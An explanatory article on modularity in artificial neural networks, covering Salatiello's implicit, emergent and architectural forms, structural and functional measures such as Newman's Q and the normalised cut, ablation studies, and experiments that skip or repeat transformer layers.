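# Implicit, emergent and architectural modularity in artificial intelligence systems

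## What counts as a module, and what are the three forms?

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of parts that do different jobs, interact little and can change without disturbing the rest. In artificial intelligence, a module can be a layer of a neural network, a handful of neurons that react to one fact, or a separate database that a chatbot searches before it answers. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) sorted these cases into three forms. Implicit modularity comes with any network of units and layers, emergent modularity arises during training, and architectural modularity is deliberately built in by designers.

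### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a very large formula that repeats one small calculation, called a neuron or unit, many times. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple curve to produce a single output. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Current language models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

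A network's parameters start at random values, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the right answer. Gradient descent works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats the process on fresh examples. An ordinary loss function has no term for keeping different jobs in separate parts of the network, so researchers have to examine the network after training to find out whether it has distinct parts.

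A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The standard design is the transformer, a stack of blocks that all have the same layout. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which travels up the stack along a path called the residual stream. Every block has two main parts. The attention part moves information into a token's stream from the streams of other tokens, while the feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Both add their results to the stream without overwriting it (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). A late block can therefore use what an early block added, so the blocks are less separate than they look in a diagram.

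### Separate wiring and separate jobs

A module is a part of a system that does a distinguishable job and depends on the other parts only to a limited degree. Salatiello describes a typical module as specialised (it excels at a specific function), sparsely interacting (it exchanges information with other parts when it needs to), and largely autonomous (it does not rely on other parts to do its work). All three properties come in degrees.

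The idea that parts may interact, so long as they interact weakly, goes back to Herbert Simon's 1962 account of "nearly decomposable" systems. Simon's illustration was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach roughly the same temperature after a few hours, but the whole building takes days to even out. The rooms barely affect one another in the short run, and in the long run each affects the others only through its overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites near-decomposability as a theoretical reason to look for modules in artificial networks, because a nearly decomposable system can adapt in one place without disrupting the rest.

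Structural modularity means dense connections within groups of parts and sparse connections between the groups. Functional modularity means that different parts do different jobs, so disabling one part harms one job but not the others. Structural modularity doesn't guarantee functional modularity. Simon's rooms, for example, are weakly connected to each other but all do the same thing.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested that assumption on a simple network. It had two groups of 25 neurons, densely wired within each group and sparsely wired between them. Each group received its own image of a handwritten digit. The right answer depended on both digits, but the groups needed to share very little, because each could identify its own digit and pass on a single bit, roughly whether the digit was odd or even. After training,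 the groups specialised only weakly when about one in nine of the possible cross-connections were in place, even though standard measures rate such a network as highly modular. Specialisation rose sharply only as the number of cross-connections approached zero. Although this is one toy network, it shows that groups of neurons can be wired largely separately without specialising in different tasks.

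The reverse case takes only two neurons. Suppose a network has to carry two signals, *a* for one task and *b* for another. It could devote a neuron to each, or it could have the first neuron output *a* + *b* and the second *a* − *b*. In the second arrangement, deleting either neuron damages both tasks. The signals are still perfectly separable, because the sum of the two outputs is 2*a* and their difference is 2*b*. An experimenter who cancels the sum and preserves the difference removes *a* and leaves *b* untouched. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found a less perfect version of this in trained networks. In some recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, disabling chosen sets of neurons showed no usable separation between two tasks, but disabling suitable combinations of neurons' outputs, like the sum above,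 did.

Functional modularity can also appear in a fully connected network. In the experiments of *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026), a special training objective was enough to produce it, but the network needed strong inhibitory connections just to cancel activity that would never have arisen between physically separate groups. Removing the connections between the groups improved the results further.

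### The formula, with three toy modules

Salatiello formally defines a modular model as f(x) = g(r(x)), where x is the input, r is a routing function that selects which modules to run, and g is an aggregation function that combines their outputs. In the simplest common case, g is a weighted sum. The notation doesn't show that the selected modules also need x as input.

In a simple example, module 1 doubles a number, module 2 adds ten to it and module 3 squares it. For positive inputs, r selects modules 1 and 2, and g weights their outputs by 0.75 and 0.25. For negative inputs, r selects only module 3. Given an input of 4, modules 1 and 2 return 8 and 14, module 3 does not run, and g returns 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 14 = 9.5. Given an input of −3, only module 3 runs, and the result is 9.

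This is hard routing, in which a module is either on or off. Under soft routing, every module runs and r gives each a share. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an input of 4 yields 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.1 × 16 = 10.6. The two schemes respond differently when someone edits a module. Replacing squaring with cubing leaves the hard-routed answer for 4 at 9.5 but raises the soft-routed answer to 15.4. Hard routing also takes less compute, because unselected modules don't run.

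Hard routers are difficult to train with gradient descent, which relies on how a slight change in a parameter would alter the output. A slight change in a hard router usually doesn't change which modules it selects. The workarounds Salatiello lists are reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), evolutionary search, and methods that make the selection partly random. Soft routing avoids the problem but requires running every module.

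The formula doesn't require the modules to differ. If all three doubled their input, f(x) = g(r(x)) would still hold, but there would be no division of labour. The formula describes only how the modules are arranged, so showing that they do different jobs requires separate evidence.

### Salatiello's three forms

The taxonomy applies to a wider set of cases than the formula most naturally fits. The examples below are Salatiello's.

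| Form | Where the boundary comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | The general design of deep networks | Units; layers; "winning tickets", which are sparse subnetworks inside a large untrained network that can learn a task about as well as the whole |
| Emergent | Training | Functional modules in networks that learn several tasks; knowledge neurons, which become active when a language model recalls a particular fact; induction heads, attention circuits that help a model pick up patterns from its prompt |
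| Architectural | A designer's decision to have specialised parts | Experts, which are parallel blocks inside a layer, only a few of which run on each token; databases that a chatbot searches for relevant documents; agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools, in a system of several |

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an example of emergent modularity from earlier work on image recognition. Networks trained on both faces and objects split into one subnetwork for faces and another for objects, though nobody had specified the split. If an engineer had designed the same two subnetworks in advance, the modularity would count as architectural, even if the finished networks behaved identically.

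The forms differ in where the boundary comes from, which does not show whether the parts on either side of it do different jobs. Layers have boundaries that anyone can read off the program code, yet Salatiello notes that neighbouring layers in very deep networks do similar work. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) states that separating modules in the architecture does not ensure that they take on meaningful roles. Reviewing the experiments, Salatiello finds that modular networks do well at combining learned rules when designers know the structure of the task and can assign a module to each piece. When that structure is unknown, as it usually is in practice, the modules often fail to specialise.

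Researchers can also identify an emergent module without knowing what it does. They find many by looking for a function, as with knowledge neurons, which are named for what they respond to. But they find others by clustering, in which an algorithm groups neurons by the pattern of their connections or activity. Salatiello acknowledges that this gives very little idea of what each cluster does.

Winning tickets fit less obviously in the implicit row than units or layers do. The network's design doesn't specify them, and researchers have to search for them, typically by training the network and pruning the weakest connections. They presumably count as implicit because the large network contains them before training begins.

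### Three other ways to divide the field

*A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) classifies techniques by the aspect of the network that an engineer makes modular: the domain (the input data), the topology (the wiring), the formation (how the network is built) or the integration (how the parts' outputs are combined). A modular network results from a series of these choices, though dividing the data is optional. In the paper's example, an engineer who wants to classify handwritten digits makes a processed copy of each image, lays out one path for the originals and another for the copies, has an evolutionary algorithm build the two paths, and merges their outputs. A designer can thus fix the number of modules and leave their internal structure to an automatic search, so a single network can be partly designed and partly not, which Salatiello's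 table does not show. A knowledge neuron doesn't fit naturally into the scheme, because nobody applied a technique to make it.

Amer and Maul also call modular wiring necessary but not sufficient for functional modularity. Béna and Goodman's experiment supports the claim that it is not sufficient. The fully connected network in *The Neural Division of Labor* suggests that it is not necessary either, unless learned inhibition counts as a kind of wiring.

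In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) distinguish modularity in the data, the task and the model. Data may already contain groups, such as class labels or where a photograph was taken, or practitioners may impose them, as when they split a dataset into small batches for training. Tasks can divide in parallel (recognise the vowel and the consonant of an Amharic character separately) or in sequence (find the text in a photograph, then read it). Only the model axis concerns the network itself. Keeping the axes separate reveals a common mismatch that classifying modules alone does not. In Béna and Goodman's network, the task and the wiring were both cleanly split in two, but the halves of the network did not each take on one half of the task. Sun and Guyon leave open whether modular data leads to a modular model.

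Sun and Guyon acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of modularity. Researchers typically require modules to meet only one or two of several conditions, such as being replaceable, combinable, reusable, autonomous or specialised. Sun and Guyon's definition drops all these conditions and requires only that a thing can be broken down into smaller things. Every neural network is modular by that standard, so the term is easy to apply but not very informative.

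Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, start from how a modular system operates, distinguishing computation (what a module consists of), routing and aggregation. The last two match Salatiello's r and g. A fourth dimension is the training setting, since modules may be trained together with the rest of the network, one after another as new tasks arrive, or after the main model is complete and frozen. The survey treats these dimensions as independent, although Ruder acknowledges in a shorter overview of it that routing and aggregation often go together in practice.

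This scheme also distinguishes systems by whether people or training determine which module handles what. Two of the survey's examples use adapters, small trained additions that change the behaviour of a frozen model. In MAD-X, people decide beforehand that text in a given language goes to the adapter for that language. In Polytropon, training determines which adapters each task switches on. Mixture-of-experts transformers, the third example, learn to score the experts and run only the highest-scoring ones. All three systems are architectural in Salatiello's sense. But unlike the designers of MAD-X, who know in advance what each module is for, the designers of a mixture-of-experts model have to look inside the trained system to find out.

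Pfeiffer and colleagues also define modularity more narrowly. They mention that ordinary networks can develop modules on their own, but they classify only systems with explicit modules and describe parameters shared by every input as non-modular. The ordinary layers that Salatiello lists as implicit modules would therefore count as the non-modular part of the network.

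## How is modularity measured?

A network can look modular by one measure and not by another. Structural measures use only the connections, so researchers can compute them without running the network. Functional measures require running it, either to record what each part responds to or to disable a part and see which tasks the network then performs worse on.

### Newman's Q

The obvious way to find groups in a network is to look for the division that cuts the fewest connections. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why this fails: putting everything in a single group cuts no connections at all. What matters is whether the groups have more internal connections than chance would give them. Newman's measure, Q, is the share of connections that lie inside groups minus the share that random wiring would put there. In the form that Reichardt and Bornholdt use in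 *When are networks truly modular?*,

Q = Σ (e − a²)

The sum runs over the groups. For each group, e is the fraction of all connections that lie inside it, and a is the fraction of all connection ends that belong to it. If the connections were wired at random, each end would land in the group with probability a, so both ends would land there with probability a².

Two triangles joined by one connection have seven connections in total, and so 14 connection ends. If each triangle is a group, each contains three connections and seven ends, and contributes 3/7 − (1/2)² = 5/28. Adding the two gives Q = 5/14, or about 0.36. If the groups swap one corner each, but not the corners that join the triangles, only two connections remain within groups and Q falls to −3/14. Putting all six corners in one group gives Q = 0.

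The highest possible value of Q is 0.5 for two equal groups and approaches 1 as the number of groups grows. Newman searched for a high-Q division of the friendships in a university karate club, and the result exactly matched the two factions into which the club later split.

A high Q can also arise by chance. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the typical range for networks with real groups. But an algorithm that searches for the division with the highest Q will find a fairly high value even in a random network. Reichardt and Bornholdt derived a formula for this value, which gives about 0.31 for 10,000 nodes with an average of ten random connections each. A network's Q therefore means little unless it is compared with the Q of a random network.

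A high Q also doesn't show that the groups do different jobs. For the two-part digit network from the previous section, Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), where p is the fraction of possible cross-connections that are in place. The weakly specialised version has one in nine of these connections, which gives a Q of 0.4. In an earlier version of the experiment, Béna and Goodman (*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, 2021) found little or no specialisation at a Q of 0.35, about the same score as the two triangles.

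### The normalised cut and shuffled weights

Newman's Q is easiest to apply when connections are either present or absent. In most neural networks, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, and only the strengths differ. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) therefore used the normalised cut, or n-cut, in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. For each group, they divided the connection strength that leaves the group by the total strength attached to its members, then added up the results. For the two triangles, one of each group's seven connection ends belongs to the bridge, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7. A lower n-cut means the groups are more clearly separated. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves it, here 1/7.

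Filan and colleagues treated each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node was a whole filter channel. They used spectral clustering to look for 12 groups of nodes with a low n-cut. Then they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the search, 50 times for small networks and 100 times for large ones. A shuffled network has the same architecture and the same collection of weights, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut, the difference must come from how training arranged the weights.

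These are some of their results, as the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group:

| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3, photographs | 24.2% | 24.5% |

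The fully connected network in the table was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and with pruning, which deletes weak connections. Networks of this type were more modular than all 50 of their shuffles. All six large photograph classifiers that Filan and colleagues tested were more modular than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles. The differences are statistically clear but mostly small. Even in the fully connected network, about 70% of a group's connection strength goes outside it, far more than in the example of two triangles joined by a bridge. Inception-V3 has the lowest score of the networks in the table, but its shuffles also score lower than those of the other networks. Most of its structure must therefore come from its design, which sends information through parallel branches, rather than from training.

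The finding also has exceptions. Most of the small convolutional networks were no more clusterable than their shuffles, and penalties on large weights had inconsistent effects. When Filan and colleagues divided each network into two groups of neurons instead of 12, none of 40 fully connected networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles. The structure does seem to be related to learning, though. Training on random images with random labels produced extra clusterability when the dataset was small enough for the network to memorise, but not when it was too large to learn.

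### Why connections can mislead

Two networks that compute the same function can have different n-cuts. Many networks use neurons that output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change what the network computes. Suppose the neuron has one incoming connection from inside its group and one outgoing connection to another group, both of strength 1. Half of its connection strength then crosses the group boundary. After the rescaling, the strengths are 10 and 0.1, so only about 1% crosses it. Filan and colleagues corrected for this when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, because training could otherwise have lowered the score without making the networks more modular.

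The n-cut also ignores biases. A neuron with a very negative bias may never switch on, yet its connections still count towards the score.

A more basic problem is that a cluster of connected neurons may not have a function of its own. Hod, Filan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Working one layer at a time, they compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They disabled each cluster and random group in turn and measured the loss of accuracy. They also generated an image that excited each one as strongly as possible, reasoning that one image can strongly excite a whole group only if its neurons respond to related features.

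More clusters than expected were unusually important to accuracy, but the typical cluster often was not. In a mid-sized network trained on small photographs, the average importance score was between 0.68 and 0.96, depending on the clustering method, where 1 means no different from a random group. In the larger VGG-16, it was between 1.06 and 1.21. Single images usually excited clusters more strongly than random groups, so the neurons in a cluster tended to have something in common. This was not a class of object, because the damage from disabling a cluster varied less from class to class than the damage from disabling a random group. Grouping neurons by correlated activity instead of by weights made no clear difference. Since clustering does not identify what a group does, Hod and colleagues recommend using it to screen for groups worth a closer look.

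### Selectivity, ablation and double dissociation

The quickest functional measure is selectivity, or how much more a part responds to one thing than to another. One version compares how much a neuron's activity varies from trial to trial during two tasks:

selectivity = (variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

A neuron with a variance of 9 in task A and 1 in task B scores +0.8. The scale runs from +1 (varies only in A) to −1 (varies only in B).

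Selectivity shows when a part is active, but not whether the network needs it. Ablation tests the need directly by disabling the part, usually by setting its output to zero. The following figures are invented to show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Group disabled | Selectivity | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | +0.8 | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 55% | 52% |
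| 3 | 0 | 50% | 94% |
| 4 | 0 | 93% | 51% |

Groups 1 and 2 look like the modules if we judge by selectivity. But disabling group 1 does almost no harm, perhaps because other neurons duplicate its signal. Disabling group 2 ruins performance on both tasks. Its output hardly varies during task A, but the rest of the network may still rely on that steady output. The outputs of groups 3 and 4 vary equally in both tasks, yet each group is necessary for only one.

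Groups 3 and 4 together form a double dissociation, since disabling group 3 harms task A and spares task B, and disabling group 4 does the reverse. Group 3 alone would be weaker evidence, because task B might be easier and survive almost any damage, a possibility that group 4 rules out. However, Béna and Goodman cite brain-injury research suggesting that double dissociations can mislead when each rests on a single lesion.

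Real networks show a similar gap between a unit's selectivity and the network's need for it. In the classifier results that *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes, removing a single neuron usually had little effect on accuracy, and a neuron's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to its importance. This is partly because overall accuracy can hide damage to particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit selective for beds badly damaged recognition of bed-related classes while average accuracy barely changed. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a finding that the class harmed by removing a unit is not always the one it is selective for. In contrast, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites work in which removing units selective for linguistic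 features did more damage than removing less selective ones. It also cautions that the studies on both sides mostly removed one unit at a time, which can miss functions that several units share.

Probing has a related weakness. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from a part's activity. Béna and Goodman found that a probe could read the digit very well even from a module with random, untrained recurrent connections, because the module's activity still contained most of the original image. They had to force the information through a bottleneck of five neurons before the probe revealed anything about what training had done. (They also used ablation, correlations and, in the earlier version, masks that select useful weights. The measures broadly agreed.)

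Saha and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. In each network, they found a single direction of activity that accounted for 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percent.

### Modules that cut across neurons

Ablating neurons can also miss modules, as with the two neurons in the previous section that output *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Saha and colleagues' main contribution is a way to search for separable functions at three levels, each of which includes the one before. At every level, they try to divide a layer's activity into a subspace for task A, a subspace for task B and a remainder.

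At the strictest level, the search can only reorder the neurons, so each neuron goes entirely to A, to B or to the remainder.

The next level allows a rotation, so the search can use combinations of neurons as its axes as long as the axes stay perpendicular. This is enough for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, because those directions are perpendicular.

The loosest level allows any reversible linear map, with a limit on how much more it can stretch some directions than others. The axes can therefore also lean towards each other. Suppose one neuron outputs *a* and the other outputs *a* + *b*. Subtracting the first output from the second recovers *b*, so the signals are separable. But *a* changes both neurons equally while *b* changes only the second, so their directions are not perpendicular, and a rotated axis that captures all of *a* also captures some of *b*.

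To find the subspaces, Saha and colleagues recorded the network's activity on both tasks without changing the network. They trained the transformation together with two linear readouts. One readout had to produce the right answers for task A from the first subspace alone, and the other had to do the same for task B from the second subspace. Then they ran the network on 500 new trials per task. At every time step they transformed the activity, set the part in one subspace to zero, transformed the result back and let the network continue.

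The dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. In the invented table, disabling groups 3 and 4 causes intended drops of 45 and 44 points and unintended drops of 1 and 2, so the score is 0.44 − 0.02 = 0.42. Groups 1 and 2 score zero.

The main test used recurrent networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues chose two tasks with little in common: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose output is never negative and has no upper limit. Others used tanh neurons, whose output stays between −1 and 1.

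| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, grouped by selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks were modular at every level, and 74% of their neurons clearly favoured one task. Only 30% did in the tanh networks, and disabling those neurons damaged the other task too much. The best grouping of tanh neurons that a further search found scored only 0.08.

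The networks that judged motion or colour needed the loosest level, the linear map, which scored about 0.28 with 15 dimensions per subspace. Reordering and rotation both scored close to zero.

### Could the search create the modules it finds?

A more flexible transformation has more ways to separate two tasks, so some of the rise from 0.00 to 0.47 could come from the search rather than the network. The way Saha and colleagues selected their results adds to this concern. During training, they periodically estimated how much damage removing each subspace would do to its own task, and kept the version with the best estimate. They also started each flexible search from the result of a stricter one, so that it could not end up worse on that estimate. The linear scores in the table match the highest they obtained across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried. Testing on new trials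 guards against a transformation that merely fits the recorded activity, but does not fully remove the advantage of picking the best of many settings.

The controls are more reassuring, because neither flexibility alone nor training towards arbitrary answers produced the separation. For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues tried 100 random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching as the learned map. The random maps scored 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps. When the researchers retrained the maps on shuffled answers, the score was 0.010.

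The method can also fail to find modules, as it should when two tasks share the same mechanisms. In the 11-task networks, Saha and colleagues tried to separate the task of comparing two stimuli from the tasks of comparing them after a delay and comparing them while ignoring distractors. The linear map never scored above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings.

These results make it hard to dismiss the tanh modules as an artefact, though the score of 0.47 is probably a little too high. The separation is also incomplete. In the motion-and-colour networks, removing the motion subspace cut motion accuracy from 87% to 51%, about chance, while colour accuracy fell only to 84%. But removing the remainder cut both to about 72%, so the two tasks have parts of their own and also depend on something they share.

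### The vision and language results

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to larger pretrained models, looking for separate subspaces for the content and style of images, and for the meaning and grammar of sentences. They trained these transformations on matched examples, such as the same scene in different painting styles and different scenes in the same style.

In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, reordering the neurons did almost nothing to separate style from content. With the linear map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did, and neighbours in the content subspace shared its content five times as often as those in the style subspace. Most of the other vision models showed the same pattern, but the ResNet family did not separate style well. In GPT-2 XL, a language model, grammar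 and meaning likewise separated under rotation and the linear map but not under reordering. Controls on Swin-Base gave the expected negative results. The separation disappeared with random labels, and the method could not separate the exact content of a digit image from which digit it showed.

Saha and colleagues evaluated the subspaces by retrieval, which means checking which images or sentences lie close together in each one. The paper's abstract describes these as ablation results, but Saha and colleagues did not disable a subspace and test what the model could no longer do. Retrieval shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but the network may not use them separately, just as the motion-and-colour networks hardly used the direction that best tracked motion. Saha and colleagues describe the missing experiment, which is to remove the content subspace and see whether the model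 stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

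## Are the layers of a network separable parts?

Layers have clear boundaries in the program code, and there is a good mathematical reason to use many of them. Neither fact shows that each layer of a trained network does a separate job. Researchers have been testing whether each one does by skipping layers, running them in the wrong order and running them twice.

### What stacking layers buys

A network with a single wide layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough neurons, so depth is not strictly necessary, but it can reduce the number of neurons needed. *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio et al., 2017) calculates how many neurons deep and shallow networks each need when the function itself has a layered structure.

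Take a function of eight variables built as a binary tree. Four small functions each combine two of the variables, two more combine those results in pairs, and a seventh combines the last two. No step handles more than two numbers:

h₇( h₅( h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₆( h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈) ) )

The number of neurons then grows roughly as follows:

- Shallow network: e^(−n/m)
- Deep network: (n − 1) e^(−2/m)

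Here e is the allowed error, n is the number of variables, and m is the number of times the function can be differentiated, a measure of its smoothness. With n = 8, m = 2 and e = 0.1, the shallow network needs 0.1^(−4) = 10,000 neurons and the deep one needs 7 × 0.1^(−1) = 70. Both formulas omit constants, so they give rates of growth rather than exact counts. With e = 0.01, the figures rise to 100 million and 700. The shallow network needs more neurons because it has to cover every combination of eight variables, while the deep one covers seven separate functions of two variables each.

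The saving depends on the function having this tree structure and on the deep network's wiring containing the same tree. Depth does not guarantee the saving for an arbitrary function of eight variables. The result also concerns only whether suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may not find them.

A network wired to match the tree would be thoroughly modular. Each group of neurons would compute one small function from two inputs, and deleting a layer would leave the next one with the wrong inputs. Deleting a layer from a trained language model does much less damage.

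### Why a network can lose a layer

In the experiments below, a layer is a whole transformer block, including its attention and feed-forward parts. From here on, "block" means several consecutive layers.

Because transformer layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, two layers that make the additions f₁ and f₂ turn a stream x into

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

If layer 1 is skipped, layer 2 still receives x, without layer 1's contribution, and the output is x + f₂(x). Suppose the residual stream starts as the number 10, layer 1 adds 10% of whatever it receives, and layer 2 adds 1. In the normal order, the stream goes from 10 to 11 to 12. It ends at 12.1 if the layers are swapped, 11 if layer 1 is skipped, and 13.1 if layer 1 runs twice, all of which are close to 12. In a network without a residual stream, each layer would replace its input, so skipping one would give the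 next layer something quite unlike its inputs during training.

So the design itself should produce some tolerance, as long as each addition is small compared with the stream and later layers don't depend heavily on any single addition.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured this tolerance in four GPT-2 and four Pythia language models, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original models' prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust.

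Deleting or moving the first layer reduced every model's output to nearly random tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in the Pythia models but not in GPT-2.

### Stages of inference

From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models process text in four stages. The earliest layers join neighbouring tokens that belong to the same word or name. The next layers, up to about the midpoint, build up features of the text, such as facts about what a name refers to. Later layers then convert those features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers remove leftover features that make the prediction less precise.

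Several observations support this. Attention in the early layers falls mostly on the few tokens just before the current one. When the researchers applied the model's final output step to the stream after each layer, they found little progress towards the eventual prediction in the first half of the layers and rapid progress later. Neurons that raise or lower the probability of particular tokens also become common only in the later layers. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy, and more than one stage can be under way at once.

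A stage in this sense is a coarse module made of many layers. Yet the same paper attributes the middle layers' tolerance to redundancy. It suggests that residual connections let training form many short paths through the network that jointly determine the output, so losing one path changes little.

### Units or near-copies?

These two ideas have become the main ways of reading such experiments. On one reading, a run of neighbouring layers is a functional unit whose steps have to happen together and in order. On the other, neighbouring layers do similar work, each nudging the stream a little further in the right direction. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, set out closely related views as the circuit hypothesis and the iterative inference hypothesis, and point out that both could be true at once. In their pure forms, though, they predict different results:

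| Experiment | Blocks are functional units | Neighbouring layers do similar work |
|---|---|---|
| Skip one middle layer | The unit's job fails | Little changes |
| Swap two neighbours | Harmful, because the steps have an order | Mostly harmless |
| Repeat one layer | No gain, or harm | Some gain |
| Repeat a whole block | A gain with sharp edges, lost if the block is too short or too long | A gain that changes gradually with the block's length |
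| Compare tasks | Different blocks matter for different tasks | The same layers matter for most tasks |

Lad and colleagues' results for single middle layers fit the right-hand column. They are evidence that the rest of the network doesn't depend on any one of those layers, but not that each layer is a specialised module with a distinguishable job. A layer that a model can lose without much damage may do very little, other layers may duplicate its work, or it may matter only for inputs that the test didn't include.

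The first layer, by contrast, seems to have a distinct job, turning raw tokens into a form that the later layers can use. But it is hard to separate from those layers because they all rely on it.

### Repeating a block

Repeating layers is a more informative test than removing them, because the two readings disagree about whether one layer is enough. Much of the recent interest goes back to *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026), a blog post of 9 March 2026 that described experiments begun in late 2023. Before those experiments, a hobbyist had built a model called Goliath-120b by interleaving layers from two versions of Llama 2 and feeding the output of later layers back into earlier ones. The model worked, which suggested that layers were more interchangeable than expected.

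Ng tried running each possible block of consecutive layers twice in Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model, which meant testing 3,240 blocks. Ng tested each version on a few very hard arithmetic questions, to be answered without showing any working (the cube root of an eleven-digit number, for instance), and on estimating how strongly people in described situations would feel various emotions. The best version ran layers 45 to 51 twice. A fine-tuned copy of the model with this change ranked first on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, although Ng had not used any of its six tests in the search.

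The post lists gains of 17.72% on one of those tests, MuSR, and 8.16% on the hardest maths problems, with an average gain of 2.61%. These must be relative changes, because if the six listed changes were in percentage points, the average gain would be 4.9, not 2.61. In points, MuSR rose by about 3.6, maths by about 2.9 and the overall average by about 1.1, to 44.75. This is a modest but real improvement for a model with no new weights.

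Ng concluded that groups of middle layers act as functional units. Repeating a single middle layer almost always made the model worse, so the layers could not be near-copies of each other. Ng compares them to the steps of a recipe, which a cook can usefully repeat only as a whole. The clearest evidence comes from another model, GLM-4.7. Repeating a block of layers that started at position 35 improved arithmetic only when the block ended between about position 43 and position 46. Repeating the same blocks did not improve performance on the emotional questions. Both the sharp boundaries and the effect on only one task are what we would expect if these layers form a functional unit.

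Ng's follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, makes the recipe harder to defend. This time the model was Qwen3.5-27B, with 64 layers, and the final comparison used 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotional scenarios. These are the versions with the best trade-off between score and added layers:

| Layers run twice | Added layers | Gain in arithmetic | Gain in emotional scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
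| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.0945 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.0972 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.0979 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.1009 |

Repeating layer 33 alone provides 94% of the emotional gain from repeating the eight-layer block. The post treats this as a sign of a small core unit around layers 30 to 34. But if one layer provides nearly all the gain, the block is hardly indivisible. The result also depends considerably on the choice of questions. On the 16 scenarios in the initial search, the best single-layer repeat gained only 0.013.

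Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, followed up Ng's report with their own sweep of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. They measured its accuracy on questions from six subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, first with each block repeated and then with it removed. Repeating layers 18 to 22 gave the best result and beat the unmodified model. With 666 possible blocks, the best one would probably come out slightly ahead by chance, so the location of the failures is more informative than the size of the top score.

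Those failures line up at two boundaries, around layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed whenever a repeated or skipped block included layers from both sides of layer 6, while skipping layers after layer 25 made little difference. Westerhoff and colleagues also compared the next-token predictions read off after each layer, and found that they changed abruptly at the same two places. A later search on maths problems gave some independent support, since the 25 most useful edits to the same model each changed one block, and those blocks mostly avoided the areas around the two boundaries.

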